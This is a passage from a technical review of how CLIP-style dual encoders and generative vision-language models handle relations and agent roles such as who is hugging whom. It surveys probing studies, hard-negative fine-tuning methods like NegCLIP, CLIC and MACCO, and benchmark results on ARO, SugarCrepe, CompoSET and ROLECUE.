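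The proof doesn't establish which encoder training will find, and it doesn't cover swapped relations. It must also depend on the altered captions having almost no weight in training. If pictures of boys hugging girls and girls hugging boys both occurred often, each with its own caption, an encoder that gave the two captions the same vector would match some of them badly, which would raise its loss. The theorem is therefore best read as a formal version of the argument about missing rivals, not as a separate limit on what CLIP could learn.

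Chen and colleagues' own measurements suggest that CLIP is partly sensitive to such changes. They measured how easily a classifier could separate the vectors of original captions from those of altered ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). Swapped captions scored 1.06 for a model trained without hard negatives and 1.91 for one trained with them. On the usual definition of this scale, 1.06 means the classifier was right about 76% of the time. An encoder of the kind in the proof would give the altered captions the same vectors as the originals and score near 0.

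### What gets lost between the two vectors

Koishigarina and colleagues propose that CLIP's image and text vectors both contain the arrangement of a scene but record it in different ways, so comparing them does not detect it. They describe CLIP as a bag-of-words model across modalities (between pictures and text) but not within either one.

Koishigarina and colleagues draw their evidence from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's vectors without changing the model. If a simple probe can predict a fact from the vectors, the vectors contain that fact in an accessible form. The researchers used computer-generated pictures of two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, and trained one probe per object to pick that object's colour from eight options. The combinations of objects and colours in the test did not occur in training.

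For CLIP ViT-L/14, the probes named the right colour for 96% of the objects from the picture vectors and for practically all of them from the caption vectors. The paper compares this with 12% for random guessing, but a better baseline is a program that knows which two colours are present but not which object has which. In these pictures both objects have the same colour one time in eight, so such a program would be right

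$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot 1+\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\approx 56\%$$

of the time. CLIP's 96% is still far above that. With pictures of two coloured animals, the results were almost as high.

A harder test used cluttered pictures of green spheres and red cubes, half of which also contained a single red sphere. Only its combination of colour and shape distinguished the red sphere from the other objects. A probe on CLIP's image vectors detected it more than 80% of the time in scenes with up to 35 objects. But CLIP did no better than chance at choosing between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that didn't.

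CLIP records colours well in each vector but fails to match them between picture and caption. Choosing between the correct caption and one with the colours exchanged, it was right 58% of the time on the shapes and 50% on the animals. This can happen if, for example, exchanging two colours changes only the third entry of the picture's vector and only the fourth entry of the caption's. The dot product multiplies matching entries, so the gap between the two captions' scores depends only on the picture's fourth entry, which is the same for the original picture and the one with the colours exchanged. CLIP therefore gives the higher score to the same caption for both pictures, and is right about only one of them.

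Koishigarina and colleagues correct this with a matrix A, which recombines the entries of the caption vector before the comparison:

$$s(C,I)=x\cdot(A\,y)$$

Here x is the picture's vector and y is the caption's. The method, called LABCLIP, leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only the matrix, using captions with swapped colours or words as negatives. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the shapes and from 50% to 94% on the animals. So for colours, in these simple scenes, the vectors already contained the information, but CLIP's comparison did not use it.

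### Does this hold for relations?

The probes recover only colours. Koishigarina and colleagues place spatial reasoning outside the scope of their main study, and they did not train a probe to tell who acts on whom. Linking "red" to "cube" resembles linking "boy" to "hugger", but a colour is visible on the object itself, while a role depends on how two bodies relate. The picture vector could easily contain an object's colour without containing its role.

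LABCLIP's results on relations are mixed. It raised CLIP's accuracy on ARO's reversed relations from 63% to 82%, but this gain is less impressive than it looks because the matrix can learn to exploit ARO's implausible captions. The *CompoSET* measurements showed that even unrelated pictures have fairly similar vectors. A matrix can use the part that all picture vectors share to raise the scores of natural-sounding captions, whatever the picture.

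This shortcut can't be used on the What's Up photographs. LABCLIP trained on exchanged words scored 31% on them, the same as plain CLIP, and chance is 25%. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on half of the photographs and tested it on the rest, it scored 54%, so CLIP's vectors must hold some information about position that the usual comparison misses. People get all of these photographs right, though, so either the vectors record positions much less clearly than colours, or about 400 training photographs were too few to find the right matrix.

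Koishigarina and colleagues' results also appear to contradict those from rebuilding captions. T5 could rebuild only 17.8% of sentences such as "an orange cat and a brown dog" from CLIP ViT-B/32's vectors, but their probes named the colours of 99% of objects correctly from the same model's vectors for captions of almost the same form. The probes' task is much easier, since a probe picks one of eight colours in a small world of shapes, while T5 must write out a whole unfamiliar sentence. A probe can therefore use information that is too weak for T5 to rebuild the sentence. This means the text encoder keeps more information about colours than the rebuilt sentences suggest, but nobody has settled whether the same is true of roles.

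### Which experiments would separate the explanations?

These explanations only partly conflict. Those based on the objective and the captions address why CLIP would fail to learn roles, while those based on the text encoder and the matching step address where in the model the failure occurs. A lack of competing examples in the batch could cause any of the failures inside the model. The main disagreement is over whether the vectors contain the roles at all.

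Probes for roles could settle that. Abtahi and Maksud's *ROLECUE* pictures of a person in red and a person in blue have the right design, although 192 are too few to train a reliable probe. With several thousand such pictures, researchers could train one probe to predict from the picture's vector whether the person in red is acting, and another to predict the same thing from the caption's vector. Guessing would be right half the time. They should train the probes on actions such as pushing and carrying and test them on one-sided hugs, so that a probe can't succeed by memorising what a particular action looks like.

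| Probe on pictures | Probe on captions | CLIP's own matching | Likely place of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | matching step |
| succeeds | fails | fails | text encoder |
| fails | succeeds | fails | image encoder |
| fails | fails | fails | both encoders |

It would take new training runs to tell whether the objective or the captions are the main problem. One could train four small CLIP models on the same pictures, using either ordinary captions or captions rewritten to state who does what, and either random batches or batches that group role-reversed pictures together. If the captions are the main problem, the rewritten ones should help even in random batches. If the objective is the main problem, they should help little unless role-reversed pictures appear in the same batch.

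On the coloured shapes, LABCLIP's matrix learned just as well without added negatives. There are only 192 possible pairs of coloured objects, so a large ordinary batch will usually contain both "blue cube and red sphere" and "red cube and blue sphere". A batch of COCO captions seldom contains such a pair by chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained the matrix for CLIP ViT-L/14 on COCO captions with and without added negatives. The model's score on ARO's relations fell from 64% to 60% without them and rose to 80% with them. Only the negatives differed, which favours the objective over the captions as the explanation, although ARO's implausible captions probably inflate the 80%.

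## Which changes to training help, and do the gains hold up?

If CLIP ignores roles because its training batches seldom contain reversed captions, developers can add them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this in 2022, creating NegCLIP by training CLIP ViT-B/32 further on captioned photographs from COCO. NegCLIP scored much higher than CLIP on reversed captions, and later methods raised such scores in other ways. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement comes from better recognition of relations.

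### Adding a reversed caption to every batch

NegCLIP changes what the model sees in each batch:

1. A program finds the nouns, adjectives, adverbs and phrases in each caption and exchanges two of the same type. "A man hugs a child" becomes "a child hugs a man". One caption can yield up to five foils, and the program picks one at random each time training goes through the data.
2. CLIP compares all the photographs with each other. For each photograph in the batch, the program adds one of its three closest look-alikes, along with that picture's own caption and foil.
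3. The model scores every picture with every true caption and every foil, and training adjusts both encoders.

Only the image-to-caption half of CLIP's loss changes:

$$L_{\text{image to caption}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot \tilde y_j}}$$

Here ỹ_j is the vector of the foil for caption j, and the other symbols are the same as in CLIP's loss. The foils enlarge the denominator, so the loss is low only if the picture scores higher with its true caption than with any foil. The caption-to-image half stays the same because no picture in the batch matches a foil.

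With the invented frequencies used earlier, ignoring roles added about 0.022 to the loss on a picture of a boy hugging a girl. If NegCLIP's program produces the reversed caption, "a girl hugging a boy", for that picture, a model that scores both captions equally has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained a control model on the same photographs, but without foils or look-alikes. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on each part of ARO. Chance is 50% in the first two rows and 20% in the others.

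| Test | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Exchanged attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Word order, COCO captions | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 59 | 50 | 91 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for only four of the 22 points that NegCLIP gained on relations, and it made the word-order scores worse. The rest of the gain must come from the foils and look-alikes. But the word-order tests are similar to NegCLIP's training, since both use captions with their words moved around. A text-only model also does well on the COCO version of these tests.

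### Which relations improved?

The scores for individual relations suggest that NegCLIP learned something narrower than who does what.

| Relation | Items | CLIP (%) | Control (%) | NegCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 949 | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| holding | 142 | 58 | 79 | 97 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| under | 132 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 34 | 29 |
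| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

NegCLIP is nearly perfect on "wearing", where the reversed caption describes a shirt wearing a man. Its accuracy does not improve for left and right, where both captions are equally plausible. Its overall score of 81% counts every relation equally, and counting every test item equally would lower it to roughly 59%.

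NegCLIP scores 75% on "in front of" and 29% on "behind", which add up to about 100%. A model that always chose the caption naming the nearer object first, whatever the preposition, would show this pattern, because it would be right on "in front of" exactly as often as it was wrong on "behind". NegCLIP seems to have learned from its training which noun usually comes first, which helps with people and shirts but not with two people.

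Hugging also creates a problem in training. Swapping the nouns in "a man and a woman hugging" gives "a woman and a man hugging", which is still true. No step checks the new caption against the photograph, so the training would teach the model to give a correct caption a lower score.

### Changing the loss

Several later methods keep the foils but use them differently. *Contrasting Intra-Modal and Ranking Cross-Modal Hard Negatives* (2023) introduces CE-CLIP, which adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the vectors of a caption and its foil apart, and the other widens the gap between the picture's scores with the two captions.

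*CLoVe* (2024) trains on a large set of machine-written captions, along with random incorrect captions, then blends the fine-tuned model with the original to recover abilities that the training damaged.

That damage is the concern of Oh, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality*. A caption and its foil have nearly the same vector, so pushing the foil away from the picture can push the true caption away too. Their method, FSC-CLIP, adds a comparison at the level of words. For each word w in a caption, it averages the vectors of the picture's patches, giving more weight to patches that match the word. It then adds up how well each word matches its average patch:

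$$S_{\text{local}}=\sum_{w}e^{\cos(\hat v_w,\,t_w)/\tau}$$

Here t_w is the vector of the word, v̂_w is the weighted average of the patches, and τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences. Training raises this sum for the true caption relative to its foils. FSC-CLIP also weakens the penalty when the model already scores the true caption well above the foils. It treats foils as slightly correct instead of wrong.

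Oh and colleagues ran these models on the same tests. All start from CLIP ViT-B/32, and the scores are percentages. The *Winoground* row appears to use the group score.

| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | CE-CLIP | CLoVe | FSC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, average of its parts | 57.5 | 80.9 | 76.3 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| *SugarCrepe* | 73.1 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| SVO-Probes, average of its parts | 84.1 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 87.9 | 90.9 |
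| What's Up | 41.5 | 42.9 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| *Winoground* | 8.8 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Zero-shot labelling, 21 tasks | 57.1 | 55.9 | 49.9 | 51.0 | 55.7 |

The gains are large on ARO and SugarCrepe, but text-only models can partly solve both. On What's Up, where chance is 41.7%, no model improves by more than 1.4 points. The differences on Winoground are too small to be clear with only 400 items. SVO-Probes is more encouraging because the model chooses between two photographs, but the score averages results for subjects, verbs and objects rather than isolating verbs.

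CE-CLIP and CLoVe also lost six to seven points on ordinary labelling, so the original CLIP would be better than either for sorting photographs by what they show. FSC-CLIP lost only 1.4 points. *SugarCrepe*'s pictures come from COCO, which might have favoured the models trained on COCO, but FSC-CLIP still scored 82.6% after training on 100,000 web pictures instead.

### Joining two photographs

Many fine-tuned models learned to give any altered caption a low score, even when the new wording was still true. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) presents CLIC, a method meant to prevent this by giving each picture several true captions. CLIC takes two unrelated photographs, each with a description several sentences long, joins them side by side and makes five captions for the combined picture.

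The first true caption joins the opening sentences for the two photographs, and the second reverses their order. Two more true captions use later sentences, which describe details. The false caption swaps a word in one photograph's opening sentence with a word of the same grammatical type in the other's. If one photograph shows a man hugging a child and the other a woman reading, the false caption could have the woman hugging the child and the man reading.

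Training combines three losses. The first is CLIP's usual loss, applied to all four true captions. The second trains the model to score the picture higher with each true caption than with the false one, and the third makes the vectors of the two sentence orders as similar as possible. Every second step uses single photographs and CLIP's usual loss. The image encoder stays fixed throughout.

Peleg and colleagues focus on SugarCrepe++, where a model must score both the true caption and a rewording of it above the false caption (chance is 33.3%). The best version of CLIC raised CLIP ViT-B/32's score from 69.5% to 76.0% on replacements and from 45.7% to 61.5% on swaps. NegCLIP scored 70.5% on replacements and 56.4% on swaps. DAC-LLM scored 89.4% on replacements in the original SugarCrepe but only 53.7% in SugarCrepe++, well below the original CLIP's 69.5%.

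Peleg and colleagues also added the parts of CLIC one at a time. Joined pictures and false captions alone raised the score on SugarCrepe. The score on SugarCrepe++ rose only after they added the extra true captions and the loss that ignores sentence order. This supports their view that false captions alone teach a model to detect changed wording rather than changed meaning.

CLIC leaves the image encoder unchanged, so its gains must come from better use of information already in the picture vectors. Its false captions always swap words between two separate scenes and never reverse who hugs whom within one scene, so there is little reason to expect it to learn that distinction. On *Winoground*, CLIC raised the group score of CLIP ViT-B/32 only from 8.7% to 10.7%. The paper's best model, which applies CLIC to a stronger starting model, scored 15.2%, still below chance.

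### Hiding the relation and asking the model to restore it

MACCO, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, does without false captions. It hides the words or picture regions that carry a relation or attribute, and trains the model to restore them. For a photograph with the caption "a boy hugging a girl", it works like this:

1. A parser finds the relation in the caption, "hugging", and an object detector finds the matching region of the photograph.
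2. The program makes a caption with "hugging" hidden and a photograph with that region hidden.
3. CLIP's encoders process both versions of the caption and both versions of the photograph.
4. A small extra network receives the incomplete caption and the complete photograph, and predicts the hidden word.
5. Another extra network receives the incomplete photograph and the complete caption, and predicts the hidden pixels.
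6. After training, the developers discard both extra networks, which leaves an ordinary dual encoder.

The total loss has four parts:

$$L=L_{\text{match}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{same}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{words}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{pixels}}$$

L_words and L_pixels measure the errors in steps 4 and 5, and the three λ values set the weight of each part. Li and colleagues use these errors to adjust the text encoder but not the image encoder, because earlier work traced much of CLIP's weakness to the text encoder.

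L_match extends CLIP's loss much as NegCLIP does, but uses incomplete captions instead of swapped ones. The model has to score "a boy hugging a girl" above "a boy [hidden] a girl" for the matching picture, which directly rewards it for registering the verb. L_match treats incomplete pictures the same way, and also matches each incomplete version with its partner. L_same matches each incomplete caption or picture with its own complete version, which stops the vectors of different incomplete inputs from becoming alike.

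The researchers trained for five passes through about 110,000 COCO pairs. Their control is again a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same pairs with the ordinary loss. The scores below are for relations only.

| Test | Chance (%) | CLIP (%) | Control (%) | MACCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO | 50.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| *SugarCrepe* | 50.0 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 77.1 |
| *VL-CheckList* | 50.0 | 63.6 | 60.9 | 70.2 |
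| What's Up | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 43.2 |

MACCO gained six to nine points over its control on the first three tests, so the masking helps on them. But the text-only captioning network trained on COCO did better than MACCO on *SugarCrepe*'s relations. Practice at restoring hidden words could also teach CLIP's text encoder which words usually go together. On What's Up, where that knowledge is useless, MACCO scored only 1.5 points above chance.

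The benefit also mostly disappears with reworded captions. On the replacement items of the hard-positive test, MACCO got 68.3% and the control 62.3% when only the original caption had to score higher than the foil. When the reworded caption also had to score higher, the results were 48.5% and 48.3%. MACCO did better than the control on the items that reorder phrases, 53.8% against 48.4%, but those items concern attributes.

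A model trained with MACCO can restore "hugging" by recognising an embrace, without working out who is hugging whom. The training never includes the reversed caption, so it is more likely to improve action recognition than role binding.

### Do the gains carry over to edited pictures?

*CompoSET* is a stricter test because its paired pictures show the same scene with one change. Delisle and Perona tested two of the methods above, NegCLIP and CLoVe. NegCLIP had a group score of 7.0% and CLoVe 5.5%, compared with 4.4% for CLIP ViT-B/32, the model both started from.

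Delisle and Perona nevertheless conclude that training on foils does not carry over to edited pictures. They compare NegCLIP with a CLIP ViT-B/16 that scored 7.8%. But that model divides pictures into smaller patches than NegCLIP's starting model does, and it was trained on LAION-2B's two billion web images instead of OpenAI's 400 million. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show whether the foils helped. It shows only that someone choosing between the two models gains nothing from NegCLIP.

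In the same study, OpenAI's own ViT-B/16 scored 4.8%, so smaller patches alone made little difference, and the web data probably explains most of the 7.8%. NegCLIP gained 2.6 points over the model it was fine-tuned from, and the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap. The ideal comparison would be with the control that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO without foils, since some of the 2.6 points may come from COCO's careful captions.

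The table shows where the gains occurred.

| Model | All edits (%) | Different action (%) | Roles exchanged (passes of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 0 |
| NegCLIP | 7.0 | 13.2 | 3 |
| CLoVe | 5.5 | 6.9 | 1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 7.8 | 17.2 | 0 |
| DreamLIP ViT-B/16 | 13.7 | 17.5 | 3 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 8.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-H/14 | 8.9 | 31.4 | 4 |
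| DFN ViT-H/14 | 10.8 | 33.3 | 2 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 11.3 | 21.1 | 1 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 13.9 | 48.8 | 4 |

NegCLIP improved on changed actions but stayed below chance (16.7%). It passed only three times on roles, too few to distinguish it from CLIP. This fits the SCoDA result that NegCLIP's gain came from recognising single words better, not from keeping more of the single-word information in full captions.

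DreamLIP was trained on 30 million pictures, each with a detailed caption written by a generative model. Training matches each picture with several short pieces of its caption, and parts of the picture with individual pieces. DreamLIP scores almost as high as the much larger SigLIP 2 SO400M on all edits. Its lead on exchanged colours, where it scored 18.6%, suggests that detailed captions may help a model link a colour to the right object. However, it passed only three of the 135 role items, and its 17.5% on changed actions is almost the same as the score of the plain ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B.

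### What do size and data achieve on their own?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Does Not Improve Relational Understanding* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 models with up to 4.3 billion parameters and 12.8 billion training examples. Larger models and datasets improved object labelling but not the average score on relation tests. NegCLIP, with 86 million parameters, averaged 70.4% on those tests, while the largest model averaged 50.5%.

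NegCLIP's average across ARO's four parts, *Winoground* and *SugarCrepe* overstates its advantage over the original CLIP, because two of ARO's parts are word-order tests that resemble NegCLIP's training. NegCLIP beat the original CLIP on those two by 40 and 32 points. If the six tests count equally, those two gains add 12 points to its average lead.

Oh and colleagues also found that more training data did not improve performance on compositional tests. A ViT-B/32 trained on 12.8 billion examples scored higher than OpenAI's version on zero-shot labelling (63.0% against 57.1%) but slightly lower on the average of 11 compositional tests (44.3% against 46.1%).

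*CompoSET*, however, suggests that SigLIP 2's extra training tasks added little for actions. SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 passed 21.1% of the action items and the large SO400M model passed 48.8%, compared with 22.1% and 46.5% for the original SigLIP models of the same sizes. SO400M's larger input images may matter more than its number of parameters, since SigLIP 2 L/16, a smaller network than ViT-H/14, scored 46.5% with images 384 pixels wide.

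The three ViT-H/14 models have the same type of image encoder but different training data. DFN, trained on web data filtered by a neural network, scored 33.3% on actions, compared with 31.4% for Meta's MetaCLIP 2 and 26.1% for the plain LAION-2B model. The 95% intervals overlap, so the benefit of better data is uncertain. None of these changes gave a model more than four passes on roles.

Perception Encoder, which Delisle and Perona did not test, did better than SigLIP 2 on SCoDA's full captions, but that score doesn't measure relations separately. Its training on video helped with actions, but there is no comparable evidence about roles.

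### Which remedies have results on people?

*CompoSET*'s role items are the closest available test of these training changes on interactions between people. *CompoSET* tested NegCLIP, CLoVe, DreamLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, and none passed more than 3.0% of the items.

ARO adds a little evidence on NegCLIP. It has 44 items for carrying, feeding and watching, though some may not involve two people. NegCLIP got 30 of them right (68%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 80%), while CLIP and the control each got 23.

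The scores above for CE-CLIP, FSC-CLIP, CLIC and MACCO average many kinds of relation, and none is specific to people. *Verbs in Action* describes a model trained to reject "hugging" for a video of punching, but it reports no accuracy for hugging either.

*ROLECUE*, which includes hugging, would be a natural next test for all of these models. With one reversed caption for each of its 192 pictures, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven points, small enough to detect a gain as large as NegCLIP's on ARO's relations.

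## Do models that write answers do better on the same scenes?

Generative vision-language models do better than CLIP-type models on most tests of relations, and several recent ones can tell who is hugging whom in a clear picture. But they have to process every picture again for each new question, which takes too much computation for some of the jobs that CLIP does.

### One run for every picture and question

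A generative model starts with an image encoder, much as CLIP does, but its encoder passes on a series of vectors instead of one, as Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*. A connecting network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. In InstructBLIP, an older model, this network also compresses them into only 32 vectors. The language model then processes the picture and the question as one sequence and writes its answer a token at a time. The word "hugging" in the question can therefore influence which parts of the picture the model uses. In a dual encoder such as CLIP, the caption has no effect on the picture's vector.

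This flexibility takes more computation. To compare P pictures with Q sentences, a dual encoder needs P + Q network runs, followed by dot products that take little computation. A generative model needs P × Q runs. For a million pictures and a thousand searches, that is about a million runs for the dual encoder and a billion for the generative model.

In the *CompoSET* experiment, Delisle and Perona tested three commercial models on 200 items, with eight calls per item per model. The 4,800 calls cost about $10, or roughly 0.2 cents each. At that price, checking a million pictures for a single search would cost about $2,000.

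### Who is acting, in the picture and in the sentence

*ROLECUE*, from November 2026, tests generative models on the 192 pictures of a person in red and a person in blue. Abtahi and Maksud ask each model three kinds of question:

1. Picture alone: which person is doing the action to the other?
2. Sentence alone: which person does the action according to the sentence?
3. Both together: does the sentence correctly describe who is doing the action in the picture?

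The sentences are in English, German, Turkish, Japanese, Korean and Bangla, and name either the agent or the recipient first. English needs the passive to put the recipient first, as in "blue is pushed by red". German can mark the roles through its articles, so "Den Mann in Blau umarmt der Mann in Rot" means that the man in red is hugging the man in blue. A model that takes the first person mentioned as the agent gets recipient-first sentences wrong.

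Every question has two possible answers, labelled A and B, and Abtahi and Maksud ask it twice with the labels exchanged. For most models they can read off how strongly the model favours one label over the other. They average the two results:

$$m=\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the model's preferences for the same answer, such as "red", under the two labellings. Suppose a model favours "red" by 1 and the label A by 2. Its preference for "red" is 3 when "red" is labelled A and −1 when it is labelled B. The average is 1, so the bias towards A cancels. A bias towards answering "yes" does not cancel, because it applies to "yes" under either label.

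### What the results imply for hugging

Abtahi and Maksud don't report a score for hugging, but their results for the picture-only question nearly determine it. Each of the 12 actions has 16 pictures, and the paper gives separate results for chasing. The table gives the percentages as numbers of pictures.

| Model | Chasing, right of 16 | Other 11 actions, right of 176 | Hugging, right of 16 (implied) |
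|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 176 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15 | 176 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13 | 175 | 15 or 16 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1 | 175 | 15 or 16 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 16 | 176 | 16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 16 | 176 | 16 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 9 | 176 | 16 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 9 | 176 | 16 |

Six of the eight models named the right person in every hugging picture, and the other two made at most one mistake. The set balances colour and position, so models can't get the answer from either. This is the most direct evidence available that a model can tell who is hugging whom.

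The test is still small and easy. The 95% interval for 16 out of 16 extends down to 81%. The pictures are computer-generated and show men in plain red and blue shirts. For half of the pictures, only one human judge can be identified in the records. The question names the action, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have recognised the hug by itself.

Abtahi and Maksud tested no dual encoder, so there are no published scores for CLIP to compare with these.

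### Right about the picture, wrong about the match

Some models that passed the picture test failed when they had to compare the picture with a sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and chance is 50%. All the sentences name the recipient first.

| Model and language | Picture alone | Sentence alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, German | 99.4 | 36.4 | 18.8 |
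| MiniCPM-V-4.5, Turkish | 100.0 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, Japanese | 99.4 | 100.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Turkish | 99.0 | 100.0 | 65.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B's low German score is mainly a language problem. Without a picture, it identified the agent in only eight of 22 German sentences, but it was right on all the recipient-first sentences in the other five languages. MiniCPM-V-4.5 also misread most English passives, getting 11.4% right.

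InternVL3.5-8B had a different problem. It interpreted the Japanese sentences and the pictures correctly, but it accepted 90.3% of the mismatched sentences as well as 99.4% of the matching ones. Abtahi and Maksud then had a program compare the model's two separate answers and record a match if both named the same person, which was right 99.4% of the time. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes", with the threshold set using the other actions, raised the direct score from 54.5% to 87.8%. Much of the failure was therefore a bias towards "yes", comparable to CLIP's bias towards certain captions.

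Qwen3-VL-8B was right 62.5% of the time on Japanese sentences that name the agent first when it was given the ordinary question. Its score fell to 54.2% when Abtahi and Maksud told it to identify the agent in the picture and in the sentence before answering.

Larger models mostly avoided these failures. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect in all six languages, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90% on recipient-first sentences in every language. Abtahi and Maksud also tried three versions of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 and describe the scores as generally high, with some variation between languages. The larger Qwen and InternVL models may differ from their smaller versions in more than size, so size alone may not explain the better scores.

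### Nearly identical pictures

No dual encoder beat chance on *CompoSET*'s edited pictures, which are harder because the model must match two almost identical scenes with two captions. In October 2026, Delisle and Perona reported results for generative models on 200 of the items. They showed the three commercial models either one picture with two captions or one caption with two pictures, and asked which option matched.

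The order of the options made a large difference. When choosing between pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 76.5% of the time if the correct picture came first and 30.0% if it came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second option. Delisle and Perona therefore ran every call with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

They scored the open models differently, by the average per-token probability of each caption given the picture. The table gives the percentage of items passed.

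| Model | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 47.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 30.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 36.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5% on 200 items, about three times the best dual encoder's group score of 13.9% on the full collection. The 95% interval for Sonnet's score is about 36% to 49%, so its lead is clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same as the best dual encoder.

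However, chance is lower for the commercial models than the 16.7% for dual encoders. A commercial model gives four separate answers, so guessing would get all four right one time in 16, or about 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the captions for *CompoSET*.

The open models' near-zero text-to-image scores are partly due to the scoring method. The probability a model assigns to a caption depends on the picture in ways unrelated to whether the caption matches, so comparing these probabilities between pictures is unreliable. Delisle and Perona treat the image-to-text score as the main result for these models.

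There are no separate results for edits that change an action or exchange roles. If the 200 items have the same mix as the full collection, only about five of them exchange roles, too few for a useful score. The makers of all three commercial models had already released newer ones when the paper appeared, so these results probably understate what generative models could do by October 2026.

### Accepting actions that aren't there

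A generative model is said to hallucinate when its answer contradicts the picture. Qin and colleagues compared hallucinations about objects and actions on the same 1,500 images, so differences between pictures couldn't affect the result. Four models answered more than 90% of the questions about objects correctly, but did about 15 points worse on questions about actions. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures don't describe current ones. On *SugarCrepe*, CLIP likewise noticed replaced objects more often than replaced relations.

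Qin and colleagues suspected that the models gave too little weight to the picture in their attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at each layer. Picture vectors made up 87.8% of the input to LLaVA-1.5-7B but received between 4.2% and 16.4% of the attention from the third layer on. These shares alone are weak evidence that the model underused the picture, because neighbouring patches repeat much of the same information, while every word of a short question may matter.

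Qin and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the model's attention. They changed the verb in a question, for example from "hold" to "ride", and recorded which attention heads (the units that calculate these weights) shifted most to other parts of the picture. They then strengthened attention to the regions these heads attended to, leaving out background regions that the least sensitive heads also attended to. The method needs no further training.

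It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on action questions about real photographs from 71.1% to 78.1%. The paper also reports F1, which ignores correct "no" answers. Together, the two measures show that correct "no" answers rose from about 22% to 31% of all questions, while correct "yes" answers fell from 49% to 47%. The model became better at rejecting actions that weren't in the picture, so the picture vectors must have contained some information that it had not been using.

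These questions replace one verb with another and never exchange the participants. They also don't show how much the wording helps a model answer. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) found that generative models can also use the kind of text-only shortcuts described in *SugarCrepe*. When it replaced the pictures with a plain grey image, six models scored between 66% and 95% on 500 questions about parts and wholes, compared with 67% to 95% with the pictures. On questions about position, where chance was 33.3%, three newer small models scored only 40% to 51%. Good results on who is hugging whom therefore don't mean that a generative model is reliable on relations in general.

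### Using an image generator as a judge

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can also choose between captions. It learns to draw by removing random noise from pictures under the guidance of a caption. To use it as a classifier, a program adds known noise to a photograph and measures how well the network predicts that noise when given each caption:

$$\text{error}(C)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left\lVert\,\epsilon_j-\hat\epsilon(z_j,t_j,C)\,\right\rVert^2$$

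Here ε_j is the noise added in trial j, t_j is its strength, z_j is the noisy picture in compressed form, and ε̂ is the network's prediction given caption C. The method picks the caption with the lowest error. If the photograph shows a hug, the network should predict the noise more accurately when given "two people hugging" than when given "two people shaking hands".

An image generator has to reproduce the whole picture, so it might learn arrangements that CLIP can ignore. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with five CLIP models on 33 tasks. Stable Diffusion 3 did best on position, but the diffusion models generally only matched CLIP on complex attributes and did worse on objects and counting. The comparison has no category for actions such as hugging.

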